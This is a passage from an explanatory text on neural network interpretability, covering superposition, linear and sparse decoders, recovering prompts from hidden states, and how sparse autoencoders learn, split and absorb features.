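| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
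| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The linear readout takes the dot product of the activation vector with each feature direction, and it gives wrong values even when only one feature is active. Other linear maps come closer, but none is exact. For example, shrinking every reading by a third lowers the total squared error for a single feature at full strength from 0.5 to 0.33. The three directions add up to zero, so a linear map's readings for any given feature, taken with each direction as input in turn, also add up to zero and can't be 1, 0 and 0. Adding a constant could fix this, but then the decoder would give nonzero readings when no feature is active.

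The ReLU readout replaces negative results with zero, which makes it exact when only one feature is active, whatever its strength. When two features are equally strong, it identifies the right pair but halves their strengths. In the third row, it misses feature 2, as it does whenever one of two active features is less than half as strong as the other.

The last decoder looks for non-negative feature values that reproduce the activation vector exactly and have the smallest possible total. It gets every row right except the last, which no decoder could get right. Its success depends on the ban on negative values. If the decoder may use negative values and minimises the sum of absolute values, its answer to the third row is 0.6, 0 and −0.4. This answer fits the vector as well as the true one does, but its absolute values sum to 1.0 instead of 1.4.

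Searching for the list with the fewest active features is impractical for a large dictionary, because there are about 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million. Minimising the total size is much easier because it is a linear programme, and under suitable conditions it gives the same answer. Another option is matching pursuit, which finds the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution and reads what is left. In the third row, subtracting 0.8 of feature 1 leaves (0, 0.35). Feature 2 now has a positive reading of 0.3, and refitting both features together gives the right strengths.

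### How many neurons each decoder needs

These differences grow quickly with the number of active features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that about k² log n neurons are enough for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, whichever k of the n features are active. They also proved that this is impossible with many fewer neurons, however the features are arranged.

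The k² arises because interference from active features adds up. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can shift a readout by at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by around 1/√d, so the overlaps become small enough when d is around k²/ε². The logarithm is needed for this to hold for all pairs of features at once.

The lower limit is harder to prove because the readouts need not point in the same directions as the features. Garg and colleagues consider a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. With d neurons, the table has at most d linearly independent rows. A large table with few independent rows can't have ones on its diagonal and only tiny numbers elsewhere, so if d is too small, some readout responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and when those k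 features are active together, their interference exceeds the allowed error.

| Decoder | Neurons | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | about k² log n | every combination, to within a fixed error |
| Linear map with a constant and ReLU | no large saving | whether each feature is present, for every combination |
| One linear map, random directions | k log n is enough | a given combination, with high probability |
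| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) is enough | every combination, exactly |

Garg and colleagues studied features that are either present or absent, and asked when a decoder can tell which. A ReLU saves little, even though it helped a lot in the example, because it never reverses the order of two readings. If a feature's reading can be lower when it is present than when it is absent, no constant and no ReLU will separate the two cases. The third row of the table of decoders has this problem, since feature 2 reads −0.1 when it is present and 0 for an empty input.

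The k² comes from requiring the linear map to work for every combination of active features, including the worst. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that the map needs far fewer neurons for a typical combination. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance, much of the interference cancels because some of it is positive and some negative.

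For a million features, 20 of them active, with an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the papers' formulas give about 103,000 neurons for the construction by Garg and colleagues and about 3,100 for Vompa's bound. Activation vectors in language models typically have thousands of entries, so only the second figure is realistic. Noise raises that figure because noise and interference share the allowed error. Reserving half of the allowed error for noise quadruples the number of neurons required.

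Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. A slightly tighter version of the bound predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. But the simulations used random feature directions, which training doesn't produce. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. If their directions are similar, each strengthens the reading of the other, which usually helps but could be a problem in a text about Christmas in July.

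A network could in principle store real tags instead. Vompa mentions a layout like ordinary computer memory, which would hold the k strongest values along with the index number of each feature, so 20 active features would need only 40 numbers. But a small error in an index number turns one feature into a completely different one, whereas a small error in a sum of directions shifts the readings only slightly. Such a layout also changes in jumps, which makes it very hard to learn by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains nearly all networks. This is a good reason to expect a trained network to use overlapping directions rather than tagged values.

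Which features can be recovered also depends on the decoder. A researcher can run any decoder, but a neuron in the next layer computes only a linear map followed by a simple function. If a feature can be recovered only by sparse optimisation, the researcher can recover it but the next layer can't do so directly. Several layers together could do better, since transformers are able to carry out step-by-step sparse decoding, though trained transformers may not do this.

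### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

All of these difficulties come from having more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons alone don't imply any of them, as the rotated two-neuron layer showed earlier. The same is true of larger layers. Suppose four neurons represent four features, and each neuron adds or subtracts half of every feature:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
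|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every neuron responds equally strongly to every feature, so these are about as polysemantic as neurons can be. But the four features' columns are at right angles, so a linear readout is exact. If feature 2 is at 0.6 and feature 4 at 1, the neurons' activations are 0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying these by the matching entries of feature 2's column and adding the results gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. The readout is exact even when all four features are active at once, with any values, positive or negative.

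The table is a rotated or reflected version of a layer in which each neuron has one feature. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles, so they lose no information and don't amplify noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accordingly defines superposition by the overlaps between feature directions, which neither operation changes, rather than by what the neurons respond to.

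Training can also mix features in one neuron for no particular benefit. The survey describes experiments with small networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and a training penalty that encourages sparse activations then kept them there.

Sometimes the mixture is what the computation needs. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

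xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Some of its neurons would then respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that every neuron responds to both, and might call them all polysemantic. But two dimensions are enough to represent the two quantities. One could just as well call the sum and the difference the real features, and then each neuron would have exactly one.

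A neuron may also represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. For example, a neuron might track the entropy of a physical system. Its activation would rise when the system gets warmer or when two separate gases mix. To someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics, these would look like two unrelated features.

In other cases, the sum of directions, h = Wf, is the wrong description. A neuron could store one feature in the first decimal place of its value and another in the second, so that 0.37 means 3 and 7. Someone who knew this rule could recover both features, but no dictionary of directions would separate them. A network could also memorise a large set of items by giving each an arbitrary pattern of high and low activations. Its neurons would then respond to unrelated items, and there might be no smaller set of features to find. Mathematicians use codes like these to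 prove how much a network can store. Trained networks are unlikely to use the extreme versions, which need more numerical precision than real activations have.

Decoding an activation would require a different step in each case. A rotation only has to be undone, an unfamiliar concept needs a better description, and a code in decimal places needs a nonlinear rule.

### Different prompts give different hidden states

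In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that language models built on the standard type of transformer almost never lose information about their input, even if feature values can collide. With probability one, two different prompts give different hidden states at their last token, where the hidden state is the residual stream at one position in the text.

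The proof uses the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states, which is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token at which they differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because its steps can't map a region with volume into a set with none.

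The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, random starting weights, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU has a corner at zero. One can also construct exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. More importantly for work with real activations, the theorem guarantees that two hidden states differ but not by how much, so they could in principle be too close for a computer to tell apart.

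Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and program code, and compared all five billion pairs in each of six models. They counted two prompts as colliding if their hidden states were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model. They again found none. Storing the weights with only four bits each didn't produce collisions either.

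They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the hidden states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and does the same for the second position, and so on to the end. If noise shifts a state by less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states, SIPIT still picks the right token. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

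Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. It adjusts an artificial token continuously and picks a real one only at the end. It recovered 67% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT was faster and recovered every prompt correctly. Most of the newer method's errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. When the method chose a wrong token, the recomputed hidden states stopped matching the originals, so someone without the original text could see that the recovery had failed.

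### Recovering the prompt is not recovering the features

A hidden state identifies the whole text that produced it, but that doesn't make it a tag for the active features. A feature is a property that the network represents, and the text doesn't show which of its properties the network represents. For example, a prompt may mention a cat without the layer representing "cat".

Prompts with different active features can also produce nearly identical activations. In the three-feature layer, an input with no active features gives (0, 0), and one with strengths 1.0001, 1 and 1 gives (0.0001, 0). With exact numbers, a table of every prompt's activations would distinguish the two inputs. A sparse decoder would still interpret the second vector as a weakly active feature 1 and miss that all three features are strongly active.

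The proof also applies to untrained networks, whose random weights already give different hidden states for different prompts. Being able to recover the prompt therefore can't be evidence that the network has organised its activations into features.

Most of what distinguishes one prompt from another also lies outside the directions to which the model's predictions are most sensitive. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, estimated the 128 directions in each of ten models along which small changes affect the model's loss the most. Keeping only those directions shrinks the distance between prompts about as much as keeping any other 128 would. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, roughly 18% of the distance is left.

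If a program uses a union, someone who recovered the program's complete input could run it again and see which member it writes, because the source code specifies the member at every write. Running a language model again on a recovered prompt reproduces the activations but doesn't identify the features behind them, because no instruction in the model specifies which feature to write.

A sufficiently complex decoder can hide this gap. It could recover the prompt from the hidden state, compute any property of the text itself, and report that property as if the network had represented it. More generally, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if different inputs give different activations in every layer and the map between activations and variables may be arbitrarily complex. In experiments on two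 small reasoning tasks, the match was almost perfect even for networks with random weights. The paper suggests restricting the map to linear functions where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

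## Learning the feature directions from activations alone

Researchers have to estimate the feature directions from the activation vectors that a trained network produces on ordinary inputs, because the network doesn't come with a list of them. Most use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) calls each learned entry a latent and keeps the word "feature" for a property of the network that a latent may capture. The distinction matters because a latent exists as soon as training ends, whether or not it matches anything in the network.

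### Why a dictionary isn't a tag

A dictionary is the same for every activation vector, so it is more like a union's declaration than a tag. The declaration of `union Number` lists a float and an integer as possible types, but it doesn't specify which one is currently stored.

A tag that named which 20 of a million features are active would add about 340 bits to every activation vector. The dictionary adds none of these bits and only lets us work out the active features from the vector when the vector determines them.

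The autoencoder computes its latents, which list the active dictionary entries for each input, from the activation vector. Inputs with the same vector therefore get the same list, so the list can't serve as a tag that distinguishes them. The dictionary does add information from other inputs, because training finds directions that are useful across millions of vectors. That information can help decode a single vector, just as base rates helped interpret a single neuron.

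A learned dictionary is also less trustworthy than a declaration. A programmer writes a declaration before the program runs, and the compiler lays out memory to match it. Learning a dictionary from activations is like guessing the declaration from nothing but copies of the program's memory.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

To collect training data, researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record the chosen layer's activation vector for every token. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps with 4,096 vectors each, or about 120 million vectors. Each vector had 4,096 entries, and the autoencoder had 32 times as many latents (131,072).

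Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give the equations for a simple version. An encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix of weights E, adds a constant to each result and applies ReLU:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

The numbers in z are the latents' activations. The output matrix D, whose columns are the learned directions, then rebuilds the vector:

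ĥ = Dz = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

This has the same form as h = Wf, with learned directions in place of the true ones. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the following loss, averaged over the recorded vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The training loss is the reconstruction error, which is the squared length of h − ĥ, plus an L1 penalty that grows with the latents' total activation. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ.

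If the autoencoder for the layer with three features in two neurons already has the right directions in both matrices, with b at zero and λ at 0.1, its encoder is the same as the ReLU readout. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.1. When features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, the readout halves their strengths, which gives an error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.35.

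The loss contains no feature values or labels. It is low when the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors accurately with little total activation in its hidden units. Researchers hope the directions that achieve this are also the ones the network uses.

An L1 penalty makes the latents too weak, because lowering the single active latent from 1 to 0.95 reduces the loss from 0.1 to 0.0975. Halving every latent and doubling every column of D would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by keeping the columns at length 1.

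A TopK autoencoder avoids both problems by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In every version, the researcher chooses the number of latents and how sparse they should be, and the autoencoder's starting weights depend on a random seed. None of these is a property of the network under study. If the latents were the network's own features, a different seed should give the same latents, and a wider autoencoder should only add latents that the narrower one missed.

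A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the autoencoder has the right width. An autoencoder with one latent for every activation vector in the data could reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, but its dictionary would just be a copy of the data.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose "Christmas" has the direction (1, 0) and "December" has (0, 1), and that the two always occur together at equal strength. Every activation vector is then a multiple of (1, 1). A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) would explain the data equally well, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't show which explanation is right. Similarly, two variables that a program always changes together would look like one longer variable to someone studying copies of the program's memory.

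The merged version has a lower loss. At full strength, one latent in the merged direction has an activation of 1.41, while the activations of two separate latents add up to 2. With TopK, the merged latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

The problem remains even if December sometimes occurs alone. An autoencoder with one latent for "December alone" and another for "Christmas and December" still has a lower penalty than one with a latent for each feature. *C²R* (2026) proves more generally, for two latents, that when the reconstructions are equally good, both the L1 penalty and TopK favour splitting a feature or absorbing it into a more specific latent over keeping the true features separate.

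Someone who can choose the inputs can avoid this problem, for example by trying a text about Christmas in July. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a recovery guarantee that depends on being able to choose inputs this way. But a dictionary is usually learned from the activations that a fixed set of texts produces.

### A guarantee and its conditions

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that a sparse autoencoder can find every feature direction if the features meet four conditions:

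- Each input contains only a few features.
- A feature is reasonably strong, on average, when it is present.
- The feature directions are nearly at right angles to each other.
- Any two features rarely occur together. With n features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain another must be far below 1/√n.

Under these conditions the directions are identifiable, meaning that essentially one set of directions fits the data. Their order and length remain arbitrary, and another valid dictionary may split a feature into several entries. Rare co-occurrence helps because any other feature appears in only a few of the activation vectors that contain "cat", so the average of those vectors points almost exactly in the cat direction.

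Even if a dictionary is identifiable, it still has to be found. Chen and colleagues propose a method that adjusts each latent's constant during training until the latent is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. They proved that if the feature directions are random and the autoencoder is wide enough, every feature ends up with a latent pointing almost exactly along it.

The condition on co-occurrence is hard to satisfy, and real text routinely violates it. In a simulation with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 6%, the share of recovered features dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. For a million features the limit is 0.1%, so "December" would have to appear in far fewer than one in a thousand of the inputs that contain "Christmas".

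Other parts of the theory are stricter than necessary. If each input has three equally strong features and each latent is active on 1% of inputs, the formula requires about a million latents per feature. Three per feature were enough in the experiments that Chen and colleagues compare with the formula. The proof assumes that latents learn independently, but in practice, once a latent learns a feature, it removes that feature from the remaining error, so other latents are less likely to learn it too.

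Sparse autoencoders can miss weak features even when they have plenty of latents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In one part of the model, sparse autoencoders found a latent for almost every name that was the right answer. For the repeated name, here "John", they never found latents for more than 22 of over 200 names, even with thousands of latents and many training settings. The vectors for the right answers were somewhat longer than those for the repeated names. When the researchers shortened them, the autoencoders found latents for fewer of the right answers and more of the repeated names.

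### Low loss without the right features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler autoencoder, which uses the same weights in both matrices and has no constants or L1 penalty. It assumes that features sharing dimensions are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Under this assumption, the true directions give the lowest possible loss, but the latents can still have the wrong values.

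In one of their examples, the first feature has its own neuron, and the other two share a second neuron with opposite signs. If the features' strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. The reconstruction is still exact, because the false values give the same vector as the true ones. These errors vanish as the features become extremely sparse.

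Tang and colleagues showed that the learned directions can also be wrong. When features rarely occur together, the reconstruction error is close to zero if the autoencoder correctly reconstructs each feature direction when given it alone. An autoencoder with more latents than features can do this with many different sets of latent directions, including sets in which no direction matches a feature.

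A small example shows how. Suppose that two neurons each represent one feature, with values x and y that are never negative. Three latents with the following weights rebuild every vector exactly:

| Latent | Output direction | First feature alone | Second feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + y) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − y) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(y − x) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

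None of these output directions matches a feature, and the neurons were easier to interpret than the latents. A TopK autoencoder limited to one active latent couldn't reach this solution, since one latent can rebuild a feature's vector only if it has the feature's direction. So finding the right dictionary depends largely on the sparsity limit, even though that limit also favours merging features that occur together.

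Training can also get stuck before it reaches a low loss. In another example from Tang and colleagues, one latent responds to two features and returns their average, while a second latent never activates. The first latent is therefore polysemantic, like the neurons the autoencoder was meant to untangle. Small changes to the weights of either matrix alone don't reduce the loss, so training may stop in this state.

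Tang and colleagues tested how often real training methods succeed, using activations generated from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was absent from about 99% of inputs. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the encoder weights of some latent. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Autoencoder, with 16,000 latents | Features recovered | Average best match |
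|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.21 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.24 |
| TopK | 85% | 0.98 |
| BatchTopK | 85% | 0.98 |

The ReLU result is poor, since random weights would give an average best match of about 0.15. The comparison may be a little unfair, because this test looks only at a latent's encoder weights, which can differ from its output direction. The TopK result is encouraging, although these data fit the sum-of-directions formula perfectly, and real activations may not.

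Giving some of the latents known feature directions raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 85% to 88%, so this side information also helps recover features that nobody has labelled.

The positive and negative results are compatible. Chen and colleagues show that the correct feature directions can be found when features are rarely active together, while Tang and colleagues show that a low reconstruction error isn't evidence of having found them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that both kinds of theorem apply only within their own models, so they can't establish that a dictionary for a real network is right or that it must be wrong.

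### When 1,000 latents beat two

Learning one latent per feature doesn't always give the lowest loss. *Towards Principled Evaluations* shows this with artificial data that have exactly two features. Each activation vector has 100 entries. It is the sum of a fixed vector of length 2, either μ or its opposite −μ with equal probability, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry. The ideal dictionary consists of μ and −μ. Autoencoders trained with only two latents did find these directions for λ between about 1 and 3.

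The researchers then built an autoencoder with 1,000 latents without training it. They drew 1,000 vectors from the data distribution, scaled them down for the encoder weights, and used the same directions in the output matrix. Every latent had the same negative constant. With a suitable scale, this autoencoder had a lower loss than the best two-latent solution across the range of λ they compared. The comparison used the expected loss on unlimited data, so a small training set doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained autoencoders with many latents, the autoencoders also used many of them.

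The noise probably explains this. Its squared length is about 100 on average and μ's is only 4, so the two ideal latents can account for about 5% of a typical vector's squared length. Extra latents can reduce the error by matching parts of the noise. Real activations may be much less noisy, which would weaken the effect. Still, no choice of λ made the true features the best solution here, so better tuning wouldn't have helped.

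Researchers call it feature splitting when a wider autoencoder trained on a real model replaces one latent with several more specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The wider autoencoder may then have no latent for punctuation in general, even if that is the category the network uses.

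*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting in published autoencoders for Google's Gemma models by testing how well a simple classifier could identify a word's first letter from a few latents. Adding a second latent barely improved the score for N but improved it considerably for L, which suggests that the L feature was split between the two latents. Splitting was more common in autoencoders that allowed fewer active latents.

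Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents are basic units. They compared the latent directions of autoencoders of different widths and, according to Suvorikova and colleagues' summary, found no standard set of units. Many latents in the wider autoencoders were more selective versions of latents in the narrower ones rather than new concepts. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the output directions of the first, and could often approximate a latent as a mixture of a small number of more basic "meta-latents". A latent for red triangles, for example, might be a mixture of "red" and "triangle".

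This is good evidence that an autoencoder's width affects how finely it divides concepts. The meta-latents are harder to interpret. If a network gives related features similar directions, a second dictionary can represent them as mixtures even if the network uses each one as a unit. The second autoencoder also has its own width and sparsity, so there is no more reason to consider its entries basic than the first one's.

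### Different seeds, similar subspaces

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data with different seeds and found that many latents in one run had no close counterpart in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that reordering an autoencoder's latents, or scaling one up and its output direction down, changes nothing that matters. The differences that Paulo and Belrose found go beyond reordering and rescaling.

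Which latents count as counterparts depends on whether we compare directions or activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents from different autoencoders can have the same direction and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even if both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly. For example, if a latent splits into four equal parts with the same direction, each part has a direction similarity of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of only 0.5.

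Chen and colleagues compared several methods across seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and found that TopK was the least consistent. The L1 penalty was more consistent and beat their own method in three of four comparisons. Yet on Tang and colleagues' artificial data, TopK recovered most of the features and the ReLU autoencoder recovered none. The two experiments used different data, so they can't be combined into a ranking. But they are a good reason not to treat consistency as proof that the features are correct, since a method with a strong bias can make the same mistake with every seed.

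In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello proved that different training runs are likely to give different dictionaries, and changed the TopK design to make the dictionaries more stable. The dictionaries they learned approximately satisfy a condition similar to the one Peng and colleagues used, under which clearly different sparse lists can't produce nearly the same vector. This makes the latent values almost unique for a given dictionary, but it doesn't show that the network uses that dictionary.

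Some of the instability may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents without a counterpart in other runs still lie in subspaces that recur across runs. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a plane, and a few directions are enough to describe it. One run might learn two perpendicular directions in a plane, and another might learn the same pair rotated by 30 degrees within that plane. No direction in one run matches a direction in the other, but both runs have found the same plane.

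If this is what usually happens, a researcher can trust that an activation came from a particular group of related features without trusting the latent for any one feature in that group. This is like knowing which union a program wrote to, but not which member.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a possible exception in latents from a model that predicts protein structure. It measured the overlap between subspaces from different seeds on a scale from 0 to 1. Latents for the 20 amino acids scored 0.85 when matched by direction, which shows that the measure can detect a shared subspace. Latents for functional motifs, which are larger patterns in a protein, scored low. The researchers tried only one way of grouping the latents, so another grouping might still reveal a shared subspace.

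### Is there a list to recover?

All these methods assume that the network has a definite list of directions. In a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, each direction has a single meaning and the directions together account for everything in the activations. A weaker version is only that many interesting properties have directions. Most of the evidence for directions supports the weaker version, and thousands of good examples wouldn't prove the stronger one.

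Concepts don't always come in separate units. "Dog" could be one feature, a group of features for different breeds, or both. A network might also keep count of the steps in a calculation, which wouldn't correspond to any property of the text.

Curved representations are a more concrete problem. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A dictionary could have a separate entry for each day, but its list of seven names wouldn't contain the order of the days, which the calculation needs.

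For a feature that can take any position on a circle, there isn't even a correct number of entries. Suppose that n latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, and that only the closest one is active. The average share of the squared length that the reconstruction misses is

1/2 − (n / 4π) × sin(2π / n)

The error is 18% for four latents, 5% for eight, 1.3% for 16 and 0.3% for 32. Each doubling cuts it to about a quarter, so a wider autoencoder can always reduce the error further by dividing the circle more finely. Its latents would all be pieces of one circle, even though they would look like increasingly precise features.

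Curved features can also take up latents that could have represented other features, so an autoencoder can grow much wider while learning very little that is new. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses the case where each feature has its own subspace, of one or more dimensions, perpendicular to the others. The total loss is then a sum over features, in which common features count for more. Suppose a circular feature is active in a tenth of inputs. Going from eight to 16 latents on it reduces the average error by about 0.0037. Using the eight extra latents for eight undiscovered features instead, each active at full strength in one input in 10,000, would reduce it by only 0.0008.

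The best reply to these doubts is that researchers have tested the effects of some learned directions. *Towards Principled Evaluations* trained autoencoders on the sentences with two names and described when each latent is active. The researchers then copied in latent values from a sentence with a different answer, but only for latents whose descriptions were reasonably accurate. The model mostly switched to the other sentence's answer. When they copied the values of the remaining latents instead, it mostly kept its original answer. So the latents they understood carried most of the information that mattered for this task, whether or not a complete list of features exists. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse, and changing even 32 of their latents sometimes had no noticeable effect.

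A successful edit still doesn't show that the dictionary is the only right one. The same study describes two ways of representing names. One gives each name its own direction, while the other combines a direction for names typical of men or women with a small correction for the individual name. A researcher could change "Mary" to "John" by replacing one entry in the first dictionary or two in the second. Both edits would produce the same activation vector, so the model's answer couldn't show which dictionary the network itself uses.

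## Decoding one activation with a trained reader

A researcher has one activation vector, recorded at one position in one text, and wants to know which features produced it. The usual method is to run the vector through the encoder of a trained sparse autoencoder and see which latents are active. A newer method is to give it to a language model trained to describe activations in words. The autoencoder's mistakes are mostly missed features, while the language model also describes things that aren't there.

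### One pass through the encoder

An encoder computes each latent's value independently of the others. Even TopK compares the values only to decide which latents to discard.

This is why the ReLU readout for the layer with directions 120 degrees apart returned 0.8, 0 and 0 when the true values were 1, 0.4 and 0. Feature 1 lowers feature 2's reading by 0.5, from 0.4 to -0.1, and the ReLU turns that into 0.

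An optimiser can start from the same answer and improve it. It rebuilds the vector from its current values z, subtracts the result from the real vector, reads what is left and adds those readings to z:

new z = ReLU(z + Wᵀ(h − Wz))

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product with each feature direction. Starting from zero, the first five passes give these values:

| Pass | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Length of what is left |
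|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.02 |

The values approach the true 1, 0.4 and 0. An encoder stops after the first row. (A sparse optimiser normally also subtracts a small penalty from every value at each pass, which this example doesn't need.)

Training the encoder can't fix the problem in this layer, even though a trained encoder can use weights that differ from the feature directions. Suppose a latent reads feature 2 correctly at any strength when no other feature is active. Its constant must then be zero, and its weights must give a reading of 1 for feature 2's direction. Because the three directions add up to zero, its readings for features 1 and 3 must add up to −1. If it reads 0 for feature 1, it still reads feature 2 correctly when feature 1 is also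 active. But it then reads −1 for feature 3, so feature 2 at 0.4 with feature 3 at full strength gives −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero. Training can shift the error to whichever combination is rarer, but the latent will always miss some combination.

Researchers accept this because encoders use little compute. The Llama autoencoder described earlier needs about 537 million multiplications for one pass, and an optimiser needs that many for every pass it makes. The extra passes are practical for a single puzzling activation, but they help only if the dictionary contains the right directions.

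### Absorption

Training can produce a dictionary in which a feature's latent stays inactive while the feature is present. *A is for Absorption* named this failure "feature absorption". It happens when one feature implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S".

Give "starts with S" the direction (1, 0) and "short" the direction (0, 1). Suppose the first feature occurs alone in a tenth of inputs and both occur together in another tenth, always at full strength. With one latent per feature, the total activation is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The average that the L1 penalty charges for is therefore

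0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3

If the second latent's output direction is tilted to (s, 1), that latent supplies part of the S feature, so the first latent needs a value of only 1 − s when both features are present. The average becomes 0.3 − 0.1s, which falls to 0.2 as s rises to 1. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so no term in the loss opposes the tilt.

| Input | Activation vector | One latent per feature | After absorption |
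|---|---|---|---|
| starts with S, another word | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

In these figures, the second output direction can be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the second latent needs a value of 1.41 to rebuild (1, 1), and the average is 0.24 instead of 0.2, which is still below 0.3.

The encoder needs only a small change to do this. If x and y are the two entries of the activation vector, the first latent computes ReLU(x − y) instead of ReLU(x). Absorption can also be partial. For example, a "short" feature at 0.4 would leave the S latent at 0.6.

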